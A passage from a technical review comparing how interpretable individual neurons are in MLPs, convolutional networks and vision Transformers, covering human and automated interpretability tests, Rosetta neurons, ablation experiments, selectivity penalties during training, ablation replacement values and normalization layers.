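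Not all of these units are neurons in the strict sense. In the convolutional networks, many are outputs of convolution or normalization layers before the nonlinearity, averaged over the image. In the vision Transformers, the plan was to use only units from the MLP blocks. But a later paper's examples from the data include an output coordinate of an MLP block and a coordinate of a normalization layer, neither of which comes directly after a nonlinearity.

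Zimmermann and colleagues also tested images generated by computer to activate a unit as strongly as possible. In every convolutional network, these images helped people less than photographs did. The researchers left out the vision Transformers because there was no accepted way to generate the images for them. Ghiasi and others had proposed a method in 2022, and their work suggested visualizing the MLP blocks. Zimmermann and colleagues adopted that suggestion but rejected the method because one step adds large-scale noise to the image. They argued that this amounts to a random search for images that activate the unit, and found that the images became unintelligible with less noise. If they are right, comparing these images with those from a convolutional network would partly compare two methods of generating images.

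### Correcting for guesses by elimination

Participants can sometimes solve the task without knowing what activates the unit. If the nine weak examples all show corn, and one of the new images shows corn too, the other new image is probably the answer. To measure how much this helps, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the nine strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about it. Participants were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the vision Transformer ViT-B/32.

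In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 80 percent. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's new baseline and conclude that the order reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. ResNet-50 achieved 57.5 percent of its possible gain of 40 points, and ViT-B/32 achieved 56.9 percent of its possible 46.4, so by this calculation they are practically equal. The control covers only these two models and gives no good reason to prefer either architecture.

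### An automated test of 835 vision models

Human tests are too expensive for whole networks, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a similarity score for images fitted to human judgements. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of examples $E$, with plus signs for strong activation and minus signs for weak. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

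$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ adjusts the result to the range of human scores. The probability is high if each new image resembles its own set more than the other one. A unit's score is the average over 20 such tasks.

These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results across models and 0.80 across units, and noise in the human answers limits the correlation across units to about 0.82. However, the formula also allows the correct answer to be found by elimination. If the strong examples are uninformative, the two terms with $E^+$ cancel, but $p$ is still above one half when the weak images resemble each other.

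The 835 models, which together have more than 70 million units, had average scores between about 0.80 and 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Most of the differences between models came from their least interpretable units, since the best units scored about equally well in every model. The models differ in architecture, training data and training recipe at once, and the paper doesn't compare architecture families as such.

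Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also compare types of layer. Fully connected layers scored slightly higher than convolutional ones, followed by batch normalization and then layer normalization. This ranking is hard to turn into a claim about Transformers because it is unclear which Transformer units were measured. The paper describes them as linear layers "in each attention head" and cites the 2023 study for this choice, but that study describes them as units of the MLP blocks.

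Wider layers also scored higher on average, as would be expected if extra neurons reduce superposition. For convolutional and fully connected layers, the correlation between width and score was 0.94 after averaging the layers into five groups by width, but only 0.26 across individual layers, so width explains little about any particular layer's score.

The collection includes MLP-Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP, which process images mainly with fully connected layers and have no attention. They are the models most similar to MLPs in any of these comparisons, but they aren't standalone MLPs because they cut the image into patches, apply some layers to each patch separately and use others to combine the patches. Three ResMLPs and a related network called GMixer had the widest spread of scores of all the models, and some of their units scored near chance.

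The paper shows four hard-to-interpret units from these networks, and three of them are in layers that combine patches. These layers mix values from different image positions, so their units may depend more on where something is than on what it is, which would be difficult to see from example photographs. Four examples can't establish this, but a low score in these networks shouldn't count as evidence that MLP neurons in general are hard to interpret.

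### Differences between vision Transformers

The main experiment by Colin and colleagues compares six vision Transformers that have nearly the same architecture but were trained differently. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which can be used for many different tasks and were trained on images alone or on images with captions. The analysis uses about 13,400 of more than 15,000 responses, from 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

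In one task, participants saw examples of what activates a feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. The localizability score for this task is adjusted so that chance is 50. In the other task, participants described the feature in words. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with a CLIP model, between a description and the parts of the images that activate the feature. Its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions.

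| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models are the same size as ViT-B and scored below it on every measure. However, the features come from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's final representation, not from individual neurons, so the experiment can't show which model has the clearest neurons. The researchers also chose the features that mattered most to a classifier for ImageNet labels, which may favour the models trained on labels.

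The table still helps compare architectures, because it shows how much localizability can vary within one architecture. ViT-B and DINOv2 differ by 15 points. In the 2023 human test, a difference of 10 points would have counted as practically important. If an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored higher than a DINOv2 Transformer, the difference in training could easily explain the whole gap. Robinson and Bonner also found that training matters within vision Transformers, but in their brain comparison the models trained on labels had less specialized coordinates.

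Colin and colleagues found that models whose features are active in small areas of the image were easier to interpret, while a model's performance on other tasks made no difference. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar effect among individual units in their convolutional networks, and found hardly any relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation is and how well people understood the unit. The first result is about differences between models and the second is about differences between units, and a property can distinguish models on average without predicting which units within a model are clear. Colin and colleagues also compared only six models, which is very few for a correlation.

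*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features in vision Transformers that resemble well-known neurons in convolutional networks. The features, found with sparse autoencoders, progress from colours and lines in early layers to objects in late ones. The second layer has curve detectors that each respond to one angle and together cover all angles, as in convolutional networks.

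Raters who didn't know which was which found the autoencoders' features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. But the autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, so the "neurons" are presumably its coordinates, not the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks. The paper also says that vision Transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks, but it cites earlier work for this instead of measuring it.

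The advantage of sparse autoencoders can also vary within one type of architecture. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, but the score for a ResNet-50 layer rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. The advantage in vision Transformers, if real, may therefore reflect which layers the raters saw.

### Rosetta neurons

A different approach is to look for neurons that respond alike in separately trained networks, whether or not people can describe them. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier paper by Dravid and others, did this for convolutional networks and vision Transformers together. It works as follows:

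1. Generate 1,600 images with an image generator and record the activations of its channels.
2. Show the same images to a recognition network and record its neurons after ReLU or GELU.
3. Resize the activation maps to a common size, then compute the correlation for every pair of neurons over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the five closest matches of the other.

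Correlation ignores scale and resting level, so it can also compare ReLU neurons with GELU neurons. The last step removes one-sided matches. Suppose only the closest match counts, and neuron A's closest match is X, with a correlation of 0.8. If X has a correlation of 0.9 with another neuron, B, then A and X are not a pair.

The recognition networks were three ResNet-50s and two vision Transformers, trained with labels, with captions or on images alone. The generators were BigGAN and two versions of StyleGAN. A concept counted as shared if each of the five recognition networks had a neuron that matched the same generator channel. After merging duplicates, the researchers typically found around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, these concepts included the fish itself, the head and hands of the person holding it, and outlines and shading.

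Some neurons therefore have counterparts across the two architectures, but they are probably a small minority. A vision Transformer of the size used has 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks, so 50 concepts with one neuron each would account for about 0.1 percent. This isn't a fair estimate of the overlap between two networks, because a match had to appear in all five networks and the images often showed only one class. It also can't be compared with the 1 to 5 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found between GPT-2 models.

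Matching responses don't guarantee that two neurons detect the same thing. In one example, a StyleGAN channel and a ResNet-50 neuron both respond where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue isn't visible. Both may have learned that tongues usually appear there.

Two of the five recognition networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision Transformer, were trained on ImageNet with a method called DINO, so they differ mainly in architecture. Comparing this pair with two ResNet-50s trained differently would help show whether architecture or training matters more for matching neurons, but the paper doesn't give the number of matches for each pair.

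### How the number of matches grows with model size

Dravid and colleagues used a stricter version of the method, which counts only the closest match, to study how the number of Rosetta neurons changes with scale. They compared language models of up to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families on about 10 million tokens of text. For vision, they matched recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters with image generators on 50,000 generated images. All the models are Transformers, and all the neurons are in their MLP blocks.

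The number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law,

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a pair of models with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to 40 percent of what it was. The exponents were in the same range for language and vision.

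The rule sets no minimum correlation. Any two networks have at least one match, because the pair with the highest correlation overall is always mutual. Larger networks also have more candidates, so the number of matches might have grown with size by chance. To check this, the researchers applied the method to untrained networks, which had very few matches and no clear trend with size. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when the inputs were no longer aligned. Both controls suggest that the growth depends on what the networks have learned.

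Gated neurons may make the exact counts too low. Qwen-2.5 has gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's sign is arbitrary. If the activation includes both branches of the gate, two neurons that do the same job can have a correlation close to −1, and a search for the highest correlation would miss them. This would lower $c$, but it would affect $\alpha$ only if the share of missed pairs changed with size.

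Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, while other neurons remained less selective. The researchers theorize that features compete for neurons, so a larger network has room for more neurons that each represent almost only one feature. These neurons would be easy to match because other networks need the same features, whereas neurons shared by several features combine them differently in each network. Measuring selectivity requires different proxies for text and images, so the language and vision results can be compared only by direction, not size.

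This fits with the human tests, in which larger models were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues chose their 84 units per model at random. If 2 percent of a model's units were Rosetta neurons, only one or two would be in the sample, and even a large improvement in their interpretability would hardly change the average.

The study includes no convolutional networks or standalone MLPs, so it doesn't show whether the same exponent holds in those architectures. The power law in two kinds of Transformer may be specific to Transformers, or it may occur in any network that has more features to represent than neurons.

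### What a controlled comparison would need

A clean comparison would train a standalone MLP, a convolutional network and a vision Transformer on the same images and task, with the same optimizer, activation function and kind of normalization. A mixer would be a useful fourth network because it applies some of its layers to every patch, as a Transformer does, but has no attention.

Making the networks equal in size is harder. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, a fully connected layer with 1,000 neurons needs about 3.1 million weights, while a convolutional layer with 1,000 filters of 3 × 3 pixels needs 27,000. Networks with the same number of weights can therefore have very different numbers of neurons, and the number of neurons affects superposition. Researchers would have to run the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of weights and once with equal numbers of neurons.

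Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison, because a standalone MLP usually classifies photographs less accurately than a convolutional network or a Transformer. Stopping the better networks early would make accuracy equal, but the networks would then be at different stages of training, and neuron-level measures can change during training. In a ResNet-50 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained, the interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass through the data and then declined. Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity in a ResNet-50 also rose and then fell in most layers. It would be better to measure all the networks throughout training and compare them both at equal accuracy and at the end of training.

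The measure has to apply to every hidden layer of all three networks, which rules out vocabulary kurtosis. Researchers would also have to measure every neuron's output after the nonlinearity and report both the average and the maximum over positions. Each architecture needs its own baseline, using untrained copies of the network for matching and uninformative examples for human tests. Training each architecture several times would show whether two architectures differ more than two runs of the same architecture do.

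There may be no study from 2025 or 2026 that applies one measure to standalone MLPs, convolutional networks and Transformers trained with the same recipe. The scaling study by Dravid and colleagues and the main experiment by Colin and colleagues cover only Transformers. The study of 835 vision models comes closest to covering the full range, but its mixers are not standalone MLPs and its models were trained with different recipes.

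## Whether the network depends on its selective neurons

A neuron that fires only for cats may look like the part of the network that recognizes cats, but its selectivity doesn't establish this. Three claims need separate evidence:

1. The neuron is selective: it responds more strongly to cats than to other things.
2. The trained network uses the neuron: it recognizes cats less well without it.
3. The network needed to learn selective neurons: it could not have become as accurate without them.

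Selectivity measures test only the first claim. Researchers test the second by ablation, which means fixing a neuron's activation at a chosen value, usually zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Testing the third requires changing how the network is trained.

### One ablation test on two architectures

Morcos and colleagues ran the same ablation test on an MLP and two convolutional networks. The MLP had two hidden layers and classified MNIST digits. The convolutional networks were an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They computed each neuron's class selectivity index, set its activation to zero on every input, and measured how much the test loss rose. In the convolutional networks, they set a channel's whole map to zero.

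The rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1 if removing a more selective neuron always does more damage, and 0 if there is no relationship. In the MLP it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

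In the CIFAR-10 result, nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Useful features in early layers are often edges and textures, which many classes share, so a neuron can be important there without preferring any class. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study by Ukita in which removing neurons selective for edge orientation harmed a convolutional network more than removing neurons with little such selectivity. The low importance of class-selective neurons therefore doesn't show that selective neurons in general are unimportant, and Morcos and colleagues say they tested only class selectivity.

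Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of neurons in random order. Networks that had memorized images with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and true labels, the five that generalized best withstood the removal better than the five that generalized worst. They conclude that networks generalize better if they rely less on single neurons, and suggest that highly selective neurons may even be harmful. But random removal measures how much a network depends on its neurons in general, so these results can't show that selectivity is harmful.

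### Damage to single classes

A small loss in overall accuracy can hide a large loss for one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single channels from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the accuracy for each class. AlexNet had learned to sort photographs of places into 365 classes, and one channel in its fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally large classes lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

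The bed channel was typical of its layer. For more than half of the channels there, at least one class lost more than 10 points when the channel was removed, and the largest loss was 50 points.

With 365 classes and 200 test images in each, removing any part of the network may greatly reduce accuracy on some class by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions. They rotated the activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, the worst-hit class usually lost more accuracy when they removed a channel than when they removed a random direction.

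Selectivity also helped to predict which class would suffer most. Given each channel's selectivity for all 365 classes, a classifier correctly identified the worst-affected class for 38 percent of channels in networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy. The two studies agree on the facts but differ on whether overall accuracy is the right measure.

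This objection is weaker for the other networks that Morcos and colleagues tested. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so a 23-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to detect. The weak correlation in the MLP therefore needs another explanation.

How much a network depends on single channels also varies with training. When Zhou and colleagues added 50 percent dropout to the fifth convolutional layer, removing one of its channels reduced accuracy on any class much less. The network depended more on the fourth layer's channels instead, and was about 2 percent less accurate overall.

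### Redundancy and comparisons across layers

Suppose a network labels an image "cat" if the outputs of two neurons add up to more than 2, and each neuron outputs 3 when the image shows a cat. Removing either neuron leaves a total of 3, so the label doesn't change, and someone who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both leaves 0, and the network no longer recognizes cats.

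Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed neurons cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least selective. They used standalone MLPs trained on MNIST, Fashion and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks with different starting weights. Their selectivity measure for a neuron $T$ is

$$\max_{y}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{T\mid Y=y}\,\|\,P_T\big)$$

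This compares how often the neuron is active for class $y$ with how often it is active overall, and takes the class with the largest difference. If a neuron is always active for one of ten equally common classes and never for the others, the score is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. If it is always active for that class but also active for half of all inputs, the score is 1 bit.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all of a network's neurons together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most selective neurons from ReLU networks generally did more damage than removing random ones. The results were less clear with sigmoid neurons.

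The two rankings disagree because neurons in later layers are usually more selective but also more redundant. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3 and cause losses of 5 and 7 points, while two in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8 and cause losses of 1 and 3. Within each layer, the more selective neuron causes the larger loss, but across all four neurons the rank correlation between selectivity and loss is −0.6, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

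Amjad and colleagues consider this the explanation for the earlier findings. It could well account for the MLP's 0.095, a figure that combines both hidden layers. It doesn't fully account for the CIFAR-10 network's result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and still found a negative correlation in the early ones.

Redundancy doesn't fully explain the results in convolutional networks either. Ranadive and colleagues removed channels from a trained ResNet-50 cumulatively, one group of layers at a time. Removing the most class-selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order in the three earlier groups, but more in the last group. If the selective channels in the earlier groups had merely been copies of each other, removing many of them together should have revealed their importance.

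The MLPs show how redundant a network can be. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the last hidden layer had 500 neurons, and about 100 of the highest-ranked were enough for full accuracy. Yet Amjad and colleagues had to remove roughly the top 250 before the network could no longer classify anything. In the layer before it, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing these disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

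A network can also depend on neurons with no selectivity. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two on-off neurons and two classes, in which the class depends on whether exactly one neuron is on. Each neuron is on equally often for both classes, so its selectivity is zero, but the two together determine the class.

### Selective neurons that barely fire

The class selectivity index does not measure how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron that outputs 0.1 for one class and 0 for all others has an index of 1, but setting it to zero hardly changes what the next layer receives. Setting a neuron that averages 5 for one class and 3 for the others to zero removes a strong signal, even though its index is only 0.25.

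Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, separated neurons' selectivity from their average activation in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. For each class, they divided a layer's neurons into 16 equal groups by average activation and by how much more strongly the neurons responded to that class than to others. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

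In all four networks, removing the group of neurons that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. The effect varied widely between classes, and no group's removal, in any layer, pushed "junco", a small bird, down by more than 60. Selectivity alone only weakly predicted the damage.

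This result is partly due to the method, because setting a neuron to zero changes its output more if it normally fires strongly. Zeroing active neurons would therefore do more damage even if the network used all neurons equally. But the study also shows that a neuron can carry information the network doesn't use. Simple classifiers could identify a class from neurons that responded less to it than to other classes, yet removing those neurons did not affect the network's ability to recognize that class.

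### Training selectivity up or down

Ablation can't test whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because the rest of the network learned to work with them in place. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. With $\alpha = -1$, an average index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so the network can lower its loss by becoming less selective. The average excludes the output layer, because that layer has to distinguish the classes.

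They trained three convolutional networks this way: ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), and both ResNet-20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.6-fold | Up 2.0 points |
| ResNet-18 | 3-fold | No clear change |
| ResNet-20 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet-20 | About 20-fold | Down about 2 points |
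| VGG-16 | 5-fold | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | 10-fold | Down about 1 point |

ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent as its average selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22. The penalty on selectivity became increasingly harmful only when the index fell below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest strength tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy fell to about 25 percent.

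A network might reduce the penalty by spreading each selective response over several neurons, so that no single neuron is selective but a mixture of them is. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. In the penalized networks, even the best mixtures were less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved to other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best mixtures stayed about as selective as before. The network may therefore depend on selective directions near the output, even if they don't coincide with single neurons.

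A neuron could also lower its selectivity index just by raising its baseline activation. Leavitt and Morcos compared networks trained with and without the penalty, using a measure that ignores shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and found clear differences. The penalty therefore did more than shift the activations, but shifts could still account for some of the measured reduction in selectivity.

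The timing of the penalty matters too. Ranadive and colleagues prevented the early rise in ResNet-50's selectivity by applying a much stronger penalty, with $\alpha = -20$, to the early and middle layers, and this made the trained network less accurate. When the penalty began only after one to five passes through the data, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. This suggests that class-selective neurons matter most during the first pass.

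At this strength, an average index of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, about as much as an untrained network's classification loss with 1,000 classes (6.9). The penalty could have disrupted early learning by outweighing the classification task. But selectivity is near its peak after the first pass, when the same penalty did little harm, so its strength can't be the whole explanation. A penalty of $\alpha = -1$ made little difference even from the start. When the researchers switched the strong penalty off after a few passes, the network took more than 20 further passes to recover. Early selectivity seems to help ResNet-50 learn, but calling it necessary goes too far.

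Both studies used only convolutional image classifiers, and Ranadive and colleagues note that their findings may not hold for networks trained on language. Other work that controls selectivity during training also seems to focus on convolutional networks. The third claim is therefore largely untested for Transformers, and neither study tested it for standalone MLPs. A language model would need a different penalty, because it has no fixed classes and the index does not work when average activations are negative.

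### Removing neurons from Transformers

For Transformers, the evidence concerns the second claim, that the trained network uses its selective neurons. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) removed neurons from the MLP blocks of a vision Transformer, ViT-Base, and a language model, Mistral 7B. For each group of image classes or type of text, they looked for neurons that were more active on it than on a broad reference set. They measured activity by absolute value, which suits Mistral's gated neurons because the sign of their activations is arbitrary. They then removed the highest-ranked neurons until accuracy on the target fell by a chosen amount, for example by 20 percent of its original value in Mistral.

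The sets they selected contained on average 12.5 percent of the neurons in ViT-Base (about 4,600 of 36,864) and 3.4 percent of those in Mistral (about 15,600 of 458,752). The researchers kept removing neurons until accuracy on the target had fallen far enough, so that fall is not itself a finding. The experiment can show how many neurons this takes and what else gets worse.

Related abilities often declined together. In ViT-Base, removing neurons selected for insects also affected performance on other invertebrates, and performance on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles declined together. In Mistral, removing neurons selected for biomedical papers lowered scores on exam questions about anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge. But removing neurons selected for legal texts had little effect on law questions. Removing neurons selected for philosophy papers also harmed predictions of European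 Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons selected for those proceedings did.

These results are evidence that Transformers have neurons with specialized uses, but they don't show that selectivity predicts importance as directly as the studies of convolutional networks do. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the damage comes from choosing selective ones. Removing thousands of neurons at once also doesn't show much about how the network depends on any one of them.

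These figures are not directly comparable with those for AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues removed the ten most important of 256 channels for a class, or 3.9 percent of the layer, and accuracy for that class fell by more than 40 points. But they chose each channel by the damage its removal did, while Pochinkov and colleagues chose neurons by their activity. The AlexNet figure also covers one layer, while the Transformer figures cover every MLP block. The choice of method can affect the result more than the architecture does. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control verb agreement in a language model, though that is a much narrower ability than predicting a whole type of text.

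Results for older, recurrent language models are mixed as well. Dalvi and others found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known sentiment neuron, the effect on performance was unclear.

### What an ablation removes

Setting one neuron to zero is a different intervention in each architecture. It removes one number per input in a standalone MLP, a whole feature map in a convolutional network, and one number per token in a Transformer. The intervention in a Transformer therefore grows with the length of the text. A researcher can also ablate a Transformer neuron at a single token, which resembles removing a channel at one image position.

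The architectures also differ in how they can compensate for the loss of a neuron. In a standalone MLP, later layers can't recover the lost information unless another neuron in the same layer carries it. In a Transformer, later layers can recompute it from what earlier layers added to the residual stream. Residual convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 have similar paths around their layers.

McGrath and others reported in 2023 that later layers of a language model sometimes compensate when an earlier part is removed. If they compensate for a removed neuron, ablation measures only the part of its contribution that the network can't replace, which may be much less than the whole. Equal damage in an MLP and a Transformer therefore doesn't mean that the two networks used their neurons equally.

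### Which value to put in a neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value. Researchers use zero, the neuron's mean activation, or its activation on another input, which is called resampling. Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU neuron that is usually off. It is less natural for a sigmoid neuron, which never outputs exactly zero, or for a component that adds nearly the same amount on every input.

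*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes Neel Nanda's argument that setting an attention head's output to zero could badly harm a model even if the head carries no information about the input. If the head always adds 100 to the residual stream, later layers come to depend on that 100 during training, and removing it could disrupt them. Setting the output to its mean would change nothing, because the mean is also 100.

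Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an ablation can do damage. It deletes information, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a neuron outputs 4 on French text and 0 on English, fixing it at 4 makes English text look French to later layers. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they look for the constant that harms the model least:

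$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The best constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, so any extra damage from fixing the component at zero must come from spoofing.

They tested this on whole attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0 percent as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the damage from an ordinary ablation therefore came from spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024)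 also found zero ablation too aggressive. The proposed reason is that every component writes to the same residual stream, so an unusual value from an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers.

Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in their CIFAR-10 networks. Setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, even though they computed a separate mean for each position in the map. This may be because a ReLU neuron's mean can be a value that it rarely takes. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 on 90 percent of images and 5 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, which it never outputs. Setting the neuron to zero causes no error on 90 percent of the images, and its average absolute error is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the mean. But the average squared error is 2.5 with zero and 2.25 with the mean, so which value disturbs the network less depends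 on whether later layers are affected more by many small errors or by a few large ones.

ReLU alone doesn't determine whether a network is more robust when ablated neurons are set to zero or to their mean activation. Amjad and colleagues also set neurons to zero in their MLPs, but in a few cases the networks were slightly more robust when they used the mean.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested another option, replacing a coordinate with the value it takes most often, which they call its peak. For a ReLU neuron that is usually off, the peak is zero. They replaced randomly chosen coordinates inside the attention heads of four Transformers, including RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words. These coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so they aren't neurons in the strict sense. The table gives accuracy in percent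 after they replaced half of the coordinates.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 to 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| ViT-Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |

In the three language models, the peak did the least damage, though by a small margin, and resampling did by far the most. The mean and zero did similar damage in all four models, probably because most of these coordinates are roughly symmetric around zero, so their means are near zero. In OPT and ViT-Base, the difference in damage between the mean and zero was smaller than the variation between random selections.

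The difference between zero and the mean is therefore much larger in Li and Janson's experiment than in this one. Their experiment removes one whole head or block on a narrow task, while this one removes many single coordinates on general text and images. Neither tests single neurons in MLP blocks, so the best replacement value for those could differ again. Using the best constant for each neuron would make a comparison between architectures fairer, but it would require 36,864 separate searches even for GPT-2 small.

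## How normalization changes what a neuron shows

The networks in the ablation experiments also differ in their normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network to a standard range. Engineers add these layers mainly to stabilize training, but they also affect how selective neurons become and, in Transformers, how strongly a neuron responds to a given feature. Because convolutional networks and Transformers usually use different kinds of normalization, some apparent differences between their neurons may come from the normalization.

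### What each method averages over

Let $x_{nj}$ be the value of coordinate $j$ for input $n$. Batch normalization computes

$$\text{BN}(x_{nj}) = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_{nj}-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of coordinate $j$ over many inputs. In a convolutional network, they cover all images in the batch and all positions in the channel. Layer normalization looks almost the same:

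$$\text{LN}(x_{nj}) = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_{nj}-\mu_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j$$

But here $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the mean and variance over all coordinates of a single input's vector, which in a Transformer is one token's vector. RMS normalization doesn't subtract the mean:

$$\text{RMS}(x_{nj}) = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_{nj}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_{nk}^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets the gain $\gamma_j$ and, if there is one, the shift $\beta_j$.

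Suppose a vector has coordinates (3, 1, −1, −3), and ignore the gain, the shift and $\epsilon$. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so layer normalization gives (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). If the first coordinate rises to 30, the mean becomes 6.75 and the standard deviation 13.5. The second coordinate then changes from 0.45 to −0.43, although its input is still 1. RMS normalization would shrink it from 0.45 to 0.07 but keep its sign.

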